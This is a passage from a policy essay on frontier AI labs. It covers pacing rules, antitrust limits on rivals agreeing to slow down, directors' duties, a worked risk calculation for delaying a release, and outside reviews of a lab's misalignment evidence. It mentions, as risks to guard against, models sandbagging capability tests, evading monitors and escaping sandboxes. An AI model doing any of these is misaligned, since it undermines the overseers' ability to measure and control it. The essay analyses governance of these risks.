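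These objections all arise because labs measure perplexity after pretraining, before reinforcement learning teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. If a rule forbade any model with a perplexity below 4, a lab could comply by stopping pretraining at 4.1, then use the computing power it had saved for reinforcement learning. The finished model might be just as capable as one the rule forbade.

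The labs' published figures also can't be compared directly. OpenAI measured its models on its own code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that Anthropic used its own data and units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. An outside evaluator could fix this by testing every lab on the same unpublished text, but that would not fix the problem with reinforcement learning.

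The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Pachocki admits that perplexity is hard to compare across labs and misses some gains in reasoning, and OpenAI wants to use it alongside other tests. Combining perplexity with tests of finished models and records of computing power would be harder to game than using any one of them alone.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree to wait

As Kaplan describes it, Pachocki's idea is for each lab to adopt the common limits individually. That wording may matter legally because the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. A court would look at a pacing agreement in stages.

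A court would first consider whether the labs had agreed on anything. A signed document would prove an agreement, but a judge or jury can also infer one from private talks followed by matching behaviour.

The court would then ask whether the agreement restrained competition. A promise to hold back better products almost certainly would, because customers would get them later. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler to avoid competing on cleaner diesel engines. Unlike the carmakers, the labs would be holding back a dangerous technology rather than one that protected the public, but both cases show that competition law protects competition over new technology as well as over prices.

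The remaining question is whether the restraint was reasonable. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. The labs would want to argue that competition makes AI dangerous, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978. A society of professional engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Court held that judges may consider only how a restraint affects competition, and that people who think competition itself is harmful should take their case to Congress.

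An agreement on safety tests would have a much better chance of surviving an antitrust suit than one on speed, because common tests help customers compare products. No American court seems to have ruled on a pact to slow AI, so this is uncertain. Private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses, and fear of a lawsuit could deter a board even if its lab would win.

A law that sets the pace for all labs would most cleanly avoid the antitrust problem, because labs would be obeying the government and would not need an agreement with each other. Congress could instead exempt supervised agreements from antitrust law, as it did in the Defense Production Act. That Act protects companies that follow a voluntary agreement approved and monitored by the government for national defence. Officials used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

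Weaker forms of approval give less protection. The Justice Department can state in a letter that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but private plaintiffs can still sue. Encouragement from the White House is not enough either. In 1940 oil companies told the Supreme Court that federal officials had known about and encouraged their scheme to support petrol prices. They lost because Congress had not authorised the scheme. By the same reasoning, the White House accord would probably not protect a side agreement on speed.

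### What directors may say to other boards

Directors at rival labs can discuss safety research and warn one another about incidents, as long as they don't discuss commercial plans. They can also lobby together for a legal limit on the pace of AI development. American law generally protects companies that jointly petition the government, even for a rule that would reduce competition between them.

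Without an antitrust exemption, labs should not exchange launch dates or training schedules, and certainly should not offer to wait if another lab waits. They also cannot solve the problem by sharing a director, because the Clayton Act generally bars one person from sitting on the boards of two competing companies. A government that wanted a single public-interest director to watch several labs would have to change that rule or use evaluators instead.

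A board may still decide by itself to slow down, explain why publicly, and see what happens. Its rivals may decide by themselves to do the same. Courts distinguish this from an agreement, even when each company knows that the others are watching. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms need only this to hold back together, so the kind of restraint they describe can be legal. The law makes such restraint more fragile, however, because labs cannot talk privately to clear up a misunderstanding. They also need to be careful about what they say publicly, since regulators have sometimes treated announcements aimed at competitors as invitations to collude.

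### Would the rules protect the leading labs?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported. The suspicion is reasonable, because Amodei runs one of the companies that the rules would govern, and established companies often like regulation that newcomers cannot afford. They could also profit from slower progress. In Gan's model, the labs' joint profits are highest under the strict common rule that almost stops research.

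Amodei and Lehane both reply that the rules should apply only to the few labs at the frontier. That protects small developers, but not a newcomer about to reach the frontier, which would have to pay for evaluators and audits just as it began to compete. The government could ease this burden by paying for new entrants' testing.

Other parts of Amodei's proposal don't look much like capture. He wants federal law to serve mainly as a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to shield labs from lawsuits. A company trying to write its own rules would normally ask for the opposite on both points.

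The form of the limit also affects who benefits. Imposing the same waiting period on every lab would leave their ranking roughly unchanged, whereas a capability threshold would stop the leader first and give the others a chance to catch up. The leading labs would therefore gain less from thresholds than Sacks's charge implies, although they would gain a great deal if they also chose the tests.

### Developers outside the rule

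Amodei estimates that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If each 90-day wait delayed American labs by 45 days, a six-month lead would be gone after four generations, assuming Chinese labs continued at the same speed. But Chinese labs would probably slow down somewhat too, because they learn from American discoveries, as the follower does in Gan's two-country model.

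So an American rule could gain only a limited amount of time without China's agreement. Amodei proposes lengthening the lead with tighter controls on chip exports while seeking an agreement with China on safety. These aims conflict to some extent, since China has less reason to cooperate with a country that is trying to hold it back. Even so, there was some progress in September, when the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

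Anyone can download a model with open weights, and no regulator can impose a waiting period on it after thousands of people have copied it. Lehane argues that frontier rules should not become a way to restrict open models in general, because most of them compete on cost and control rather than raw capability. Lehane also expects open models to approach today's frontier and become widely available. A common pace would therefore only delay dangerous capabilities. The delay would help mainly if hospitals, banks and software companies used it to repair their systems.

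### Checking that labs comply

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking three things so that outsiders can follow a lab's pace: how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well staff can oversee and interrupt their agents, and how the lab divides its computing power. Anthropic has published its own figures and plans to let evaluators from several organisations check them, with access similar to that of its internal risk teams.

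These measures work better for some rules than others. An evaluator can check a cap on research computing from the records of the lab's data centres. For a waiting period, the evaluator would need logs showing who used the new model and for what, and would have to judge whether a "safety" project was really capability research. Capability thresholds need the most judgement, because a lab might train a model to do badly on the test, or not try hard to find out what the model can do.

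Evaluators inside American labs would also give negotiators something to offer China, since each country could ask the other to accept inspections that its own companies already undergo. China might refuse, and a secret military project would be harder to find than a commercial one.

### Washington after the elections

The Trump administration has been hostile to a legal limit on the pace of AI development. Parekh writes that Washington called Amodei's September plan a hoax, and the administration's own White House accord relies on companies to police themselves. Trump had also signed an order intended to curtail state AI laws. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the November proposals received little enthusiasm outside Anthropic.

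Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill, according to Parekh, and some senators want a special committee on AI. Trump could veto whatever they pass, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. He might sign a bill on testing and incident reports, since the companies in the accord have already accepted something similar. He seems much less likely to sign one that would let an agency stop a training run.

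States can act sooner. OpenAI supports California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and Lehane hopes that matching state laws will become a national standard that Congress can later adopt. But those two laws mainly require labs to publish safety plans and report incidents. As of early December 2026, no American law sets a pace for frontier AI, and any board that wants its lab to slow down still has to make that decision alone.

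### What boards would still have to do

Under a common rule, directors would no longer decide how far to slow their own company while rivals keep their speed, but they would have more work in other areas.

Regulators and evaluators would depend on what the lab told them. OpenAI's directors learned before 2023 how easily executives can give a board a false picture, and an outside agency would know the company less well than its directors did. Directors could meet the embedded evaluators without executives in the room and protect employees who contradict an official report. They could also refuse to approve a risk assessment until someone had tried to prove it wrong.

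The board would also need to monitor compliance, because during a 90-day wait hundreds of researchers would have a better model within reach and be strongly tempted to use it. It could ask for access logs and make sure that no executive's bonus depended on the date of the next training run. Directors would have a personal reason to do this, since under Delaware law, which governs most of the big labs, shareholders can sue directors who make no good-faith effort to monitor compliance with rules central to the business. In 2019 Delaware's highest court allowed such a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, whose board had no system for overseeing food safety before contaminated products killed three people.

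Many dangers would fall outside the rule. For example, a model below every threshold could still escape a badly built sandbox. During a waiting period, an unusually powerful model would sit on the lab's servers for up to three months before the lab could make full use of it. That might create a new target for thieves, and the lab's board would have to pay for the security.

Directors would also decide what the lab did with the extra time. A lab could obey the law, spend all 90 days preparing a bigger training run, and end up no safer. Its board could require the lab to give safety staff the new model first, with enough computing power to study it, and to delay the next run if they find a problem they cannot fix.

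## How a director should weigh competitive position against safety

Until a common rule exists, directors have to decide for themselves when to hold a model back. Suppose a lab has just finished a model that outperforms everything on the market. Its safety staff have found problems and want three months to fix them. The chief executive wants to release it now because a rival will soon have something similar, and also argues that the world is safer with a careful lab in the lead.

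The law leaves this choice almost entirely to the board. The choice is hard because it depends on how dangerous the rival labs are. Directors know little about that danger and have reasons to exaggerate it.

### What the law allows

Delaware courts start from the business judgment rule. The State of Delaware explains that a court will not second-guess a decision that directors made carefully and in good faith, even if it turns out badly, so long as most of them had no conflicting interest. According to the law firm Skadden (2020), a plaintiff who wants to overcome the rule must show that the directors were at least grossly negligent in informing themselves, had motives other than the interests of stockholders as a whole, or consciously disregarded a known duty.

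The rule easily allows a three-month delay. Directors of an ordinary company can justify one by reasoning that a disaster would bring lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. But they should avoid declaring that stockholders' interests don't count. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a defensive measure at Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, because its directors had justified it by the site's public-service culture instead of any benefit to stockholders.

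OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors have more freedom to weigh safety against competitive position than directors of ordinary corporations do. The Delaware Code requires them to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in the company's charter, but it doesn't set the weight of each. Under the code's safe harbour, directors meet this duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and one that some person of sound judgment would approve.

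Delaware's Court of Chancery first ruled on these duties on July 29, 2026, in a case about the sale of a company (*Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance). Directors who sell control of an ordinary company generally have to seek the best price for stockholders. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that directors of a public benefit corporation do not have that single aim, and relied on the safe harbour to dismiss every claim against the directors. Directors who may consider more than price when selling the whole company can probably also consider more than one quarter's revenue when scheduling a release.

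Delaware law permits caution but seldom requires it. The same safe harbour protects a board that releases the model. People harmed by the model cannot sue the directors for giving the public too little weight, because the statute lets only stockholders with a large enough stake enforce the balancing requirement.

### Why a duty to the mission doesn't settle it

OpenAI's directors have a stricter instruction. In its agreement with the California Attorney General, OpenAI confirmed that its certificate of incorporation requires the board to "consider only the Mission" on safety and security issues, and to disregard stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The Delaware Department of Justice secured the same commitment. The California agreement applies this requirement to every decision that members of the Safety and Security Committee make in that role, so the committee should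 not weigh lost sales when it considers a proposed delay.

Not For Private Gain, usually a critic of the company, welcomed this as a critical requirement. But the requirement leaves a gap if executives treat a release date as an ordinary product decision and never bring it to the committee.

The larger difficulty is OpenAI's mission itself, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director who isn't allowed to consider revenue may still believe that humanity will benefit more if OpenAI stays ahead. Staying ahead takes money, so the director can end up considering the revenue forecast after all, as a means to the mission.

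A lab may have good reason to believe it must stay ahead for humanity's sake. Amodei argues that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it, such as how carefully they train a model and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, it matters who leads. But executives who make this argument should support it with details. Directors can ask how much lead time the lab would lose by delaying, which company would gain it, what that company would do worse, and how their own lab would have used the time. If executives can give details only about lost sales, their concern is probably money.

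### The decision in numbers

A simple calculation shows what the board needs to know. It assumes that one lab, the leader, will be the first to build an AI system capable of causing a catastrophe. The total risk of catastrophe is the chance that the board's own lab leads, times the risk if it does, plus the chance that a rival leads, times the risk if the rival does.

If the board releases the model now, its lab has a 40% chance of leading. Its risk is 10% and its rivals' risk is 15%:

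0.40 × 10% + 0.60 × 15% = 13%

Three months of safety work would cut the lab's own risk to 7%, but the delay would reduce its chance of leading to 25%:

0.25 × 7% + 0.75 × 15% = 13%

The delay leaves the total risk unchanged. In the 25% of cases where the lab still leads, its AI is 3 points safer, which lowers the total by 0.75 points. In the 15% of cases where the lab loses the lead because of the delay, the new leader is 5 points more dangerous than the lab would have been, which raises the total by the same amount.

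Small changes in the estimate of the rivals' risk tip the balance.

| Rivals' risk | Total risk if the lab releases now | Total risk if it waits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9.25% |
| 12% | 11.2% | 10.75% |
| 15% | 13% | 13% |
| 20% | 16% | 16.75% |
| 15%, or 14% if the lab waits | 13% | 12.25% |

The bottom row shows the case where rivals respond to the delay by becoming a little more careful. A one-point response is enough to make waiting worthwhile.

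Write *q* for the chance that the lab leads and *r* for its own risk, with 0 for releasing now and 1 for waiting. The delay lowers the total as long as the rivals' risk is below

r₀ + q₁(r₀ − r₁) / (q₀ − q₁)

which here is 10% + (0.25 × 3%) / 0.15, or 15%. A lab that is no safer than its rivals therefore always lowers the total by waiting, provided that the safety work achieves something and the rivals don't become more dangerous in response.

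The result also depends on how much waiting reduces the lab's chance of winning. In Gan's three-lab model, taking three extra months lowers a lab's chance of winning by about 4 percentage points, though the prize in that model is commercial. If the lab in this example also lost only 4 points, waiting would cut the total risk to about 12.1%, and the rivals' risk would have to exceed 37% before waiting increased the total. But if three months of work reduced the lab's own risk only to 9%, waiting would raise the total to 13.5% with the original drop in its chance of winning. Directors should ask the safety staff what they will do with the time and how they will know whether it has worked.

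The calculation also counts only the harm that the leader causes. That makes sense when the outcome depends entirely on the first very powerful system, but not for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face or the theft of a model, which could happen even at the lab in fourth place. If each lab can cause a catastrophe wherever it finishes, and the risks are independent, waiting lowers the total chance of a catastrophe from 23.5% to about 21%, as long as the rivals' risk does not rise. So before the board discusses competitors, it should find out what kind of problem the safety staff want to fix. A delay that stops agents from escaping is worthwhile even if the lab loses its place in the race.

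### How long the lead is

Estimates of the gap between the leading labs are rough, but most put it at a few months or less. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long forum critique, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to end up with less than a month of lead that it could use for safety. Amodei estimates that the gap between American labs is rarely more than a few months, which fits the cluster of major releases in autumn 2026.

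The exact figures don't deserve much weight, because CA23's figure is one person's forecast and public releases are weak evidence of what a lab has in-house.

A lab with a one-month lead would probably fall behind if it delayed by three months. But a lead that short is also less valuable, because it gives the more careful lab only a month before a rival has the same capability. A chief executive who wants to protect that month should be able to say what the lab would do with it.

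According to CA23, Anthropic's real strategy is to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use up its lead on alignment research. This could work if the lead were long enough to do the research. With a lead of less than a month, the lab in the example could not finish even the three months of work its staff are asking for now.

### Whether rivals are really more dangerous

Suppose the boards of three labs each believe that their own lab's risk is 10% and every other lab's is 20%. By the figures in the table, each will release, because waiting seems to raise the total from 16% to 16.75%. But they cannot all be right. If every lab's risk is actually 10%, the total is 10%. If all three had spent the extra months on safety, it would have been 7%, and none would have fallen behind the others.

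Directors can honestly overestimate how much safer their company is than its competitors. They meet their own safety staff and see the work in progress, but they hear about a competitor's safety mainly when something has gone wrong there. Believing that their company is safer also lets them choose the more profitable course with a clear conscience.

Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, argues that Anthropic's faith in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favour its business aggressively. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, thinks it is "partly a matter of luck" that Anthropic has not had an incident as severe as the Hugging Face breach. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety announced a public statement, signed by the center and others, objecting that Anthropic warns about self-improving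 AI yet races to build it first.

Even CA23, a severe critic of Anthropic's strategy, credits the company with models that are "obviously" less misaligned in ordinary ways than OpenAI's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, recounts that Amodei answered another critic by listing decisions that had cost the company money, including strict biological safeguards, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these were costly, though he suspects that other considerations forced the decision in several cases.

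Decisions that put a company at a disadvantage are better evidence than statements of principle, and a fair-minded board would give its rivals credit for them. Anthropic's directors should credit OpenAI for pausing its largest training run and shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI's directors should credit Anthropic for delaying Mythos.

### What outside reviews can tell a board

A board could also ask outsiders to check the company's estimate of its own risk. The closest thing to an independent check of this kind is METR's October 2026 review of one lab's estimate.

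In part of its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that it was unlikely to have missed severe misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage if it had. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They had much less confidence in the alignment and the safeguards, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

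If a lab has been safe mostly because its models were limited, a more capable model removes some of that protection. When deciding on the next model, directors who treat the old model's clean record as evidence about the new one will underestimate the lab's own risk.

The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. They did not compare Anthropic with other labs, so neither side can use the review to show that rivals are better or worse.

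A director who read only the conclusions of METR's other reviews of Anthropic would also think that all was well. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". In November, with much better access, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the risk low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

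Rival boards learn even less. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable in a race, but the redactions mean that an OpenAI director who wants to know how dangerous Anthropic is has to rely on METR's judgement without seeing much of the evidence behind it.

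Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that labs seldom make safety claims precise enough for anyone to verify. Even a good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to do well on such tests. Cotra adds that researchers at competing labs learn about one another's methods mainly from published papers and reports, which leave out much of the practical detail.

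A better source would examine several labs at the same time. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during a single four-week period. If evaluators repeated this assessment regularly and ran identical tests at each lab, every board would have a comparison that its own executives hadn't prepared.

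Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small, its staff have close social ties to people at the labs, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has at the company. An accountant with such ties could not audit a company. The objection has merit, and boards should use more than one evaluator. Still, METR has repeatedly told Anthropic in public that its evidence was not good enough, which a captive reviewer would be unlikely to do.

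Until better comparisons exist, a sensible board would assume that its rivals' risk equals its own unless it had specific evidence otherwise. It could ask each director to write down an estimate before the chief executive speaks. It could also have someone argue the case a rival's board would make, starting with the incidents at the directors' own lab.

### Limits that hold whatever rivals do

When the rivals' risk is 20%, releasing now is the better option in the table, even though the board's own lab has a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe if it leads. Many people would say that no company should release a model at that level of risk, whatever its competitors do.

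Askell and colleagues consider a lab to have developed a system responsibly if most people would find its risks tolerable, given their severity, and would accept the evidence behind the risk estimates. They add that the risk of an irreversible catastrophe must generally be very low. Their definition does not refer to what rivals do, and a risk of 10% or even 7% is far too high to meet it.

Somebody who cares only about total risk will object that refusing to release adds 0.75 points, which is a lot if the catastrophe would kill billions of people. The objection is serious in principle, but the 0.75 points come from guesses that are far less precise than that. If the rivals' true risk is 14% instead of 20%, waiting is the better choice. Every other lab can also make the same argument for releasing, and if they all accept it, they all release. And most people would not let a drug company sell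 a dangerous medicine because a competitor's was more dangerous.

A few firm limits therefore seem wiser than a fresh calculation each time, as long as a lab can meet them by itself. Anthropic's old pledge failed partly because it tied the company to a level of security that it could not reach without government help. More modest limits might include these:

- The lab never tests agents with their safeguards turned off on machines that could reach the internet.
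- If a model is caught evading its monitors, staff stop using it for sensitive work until they understand why.
- Nobody starts or continues a large training run while the monitoring is out of action.
- Executives report every serious incident to the board and to outside evaluators within days.

None of these would reduce a lab's lead by much in an ordinary month. Cotra wants industry-wide standards, but also thinks labs should keep slowing down on their own as needed and have room to do more of it.

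Some people think no limit is needed for the very worst case, because directors would leave the race of their own accord. If Alphabet's engineers told the board that their next model had a 50% chance of escaping, and that half of all escapes would end in human extinction, the directors would presumably refuse to go ahead, even if a rival were about to train an equivalent model. Extinction would kill them too, so they would gain nothing from winning the market.

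This is plausible, and it usefully counters the idea that competition leaves boards no choice. But one board pulling its lab out of the race would not make everyone safe. In the calculation above, a lab that leaves the race has no chance of leading, so the total risk becomes the rivals' risk. If the rivals are as dangerous as the lab that left, the total stays the same. The hope is that the evidence that convinced one board would also convince the others.

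Directors are unlikely to get evidence that clear. The engineers may disagree, or their warning may never reach the board, and there will be no obvious sign when a training run becomes dangerous. The most optimistic lab will then carry on. If each of five boards has a 90% chance of recognising the danger and stopping, and their judgements are independent, there is still a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead. A board can improve its own odds by deciding what evidence would make it stop well before it has a launch pending.

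### Choices besides releasing or waiting

A board could wait one month and then decide again, rather than choosing now between immediate release and a three-month delay. If the lab's chance of leading and its own risk both change at a steady rate, they would be 35% and 9% after a month. The total risk would be 12.9%, hardly different from 13%, but the directors would by then know whether the safety work was succeeding and whether any rival had slowed down.

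The lab could also make this a public conditional pledge. Under most existing competitor clauses, a lab waits for others to be careful first, whereas under this one it would begin with a delay. The board would need to word the condition carefully, because offering to wait if a rival waits could break antitrust law. Tying the remaining two months to the lab's own test results, or to an outside evaluator's findings, would be safer.

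Disclosure makes any delay more useful. When the rivals' risk is 15%, the lab's delay lowers the total risk only if the rivals respond, and they can't respond to a safety problem they haven't heard about. The lab could publish what went wrong in testing and how its staff found it, so that others can look for the same fault in their own models. It can do this even if it releases on time. Some details would help attackers or reveal how the lab trains its models, and the board may have to withhold those.

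Sharing a safety method could reduce risk more than delaying a release. Suppose the lab releases now but publishes a technique that cuts its rivals' risk from 15% to 13%. Total risk falls to 11.8%, compared with 13% for a delay that nobody copies. If the lab both waits and shares, total risk falls to 11.5%. Askell and colleagues recommend four strategies, one of which is collaboration on shared research and engineering problems. Cotra reports that attempts to share evidence privately among labs have proved very difficult, so publishing it may work better. The technique has to work on other labs' models, though, and it will do less good if it also makes those models more capable.

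Directors can also warn regulators without delaying the lab's work. Officials can do more with a specific test result than with another general appeal for regulation. OpenAI already has a channel for this under its agreement with the California Attorney General, which requires members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee to be available to meet state officials twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter. California's attorney general cannot set a pace for the industry, but the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation could check whether a fault is widespread. Directors normally have a duty to keep the company's business confidential, so the board should authorise the warning.

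The most drastic choice is to stop competing and help a rival, as OpenAI promises to do in its Charter. The Charter's example of a trigger is a better-than-even chance that a safety-conscious project will build human-level AI within two years.

In the example, a lab that did this would give up its 40% chance of leading, so the total risk would equal the rivals' 15%. The lab's help would have to bring that below 13% for this to be safer than an immediate release. That is plausible, since the lab could contribute its safety staff, its computing power and everything it had learned. The race would also have one fewer lab, and in Gan's model, going from three labs to two cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%.

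If OpenAI's directors treated the decision as a safety issue, they would have to ignore what it cost stockholders. Selling or merging a large part of the company would require the Foundation's written approval. Antitrust officials might object to two leading labs combining, and employees who disliked the plan could leave for a third lab, as they threatened to do in 2023.

But OpenAI's directors would first have to agree that the other project was safety-conscious. If they assume every rival is reckless, they will never find one that qualifies. They could guard against this by writing down now what evidence Anthropic or Google DeepMind would have to produce, and asking an outside evaluator to tell them when either has produced it.
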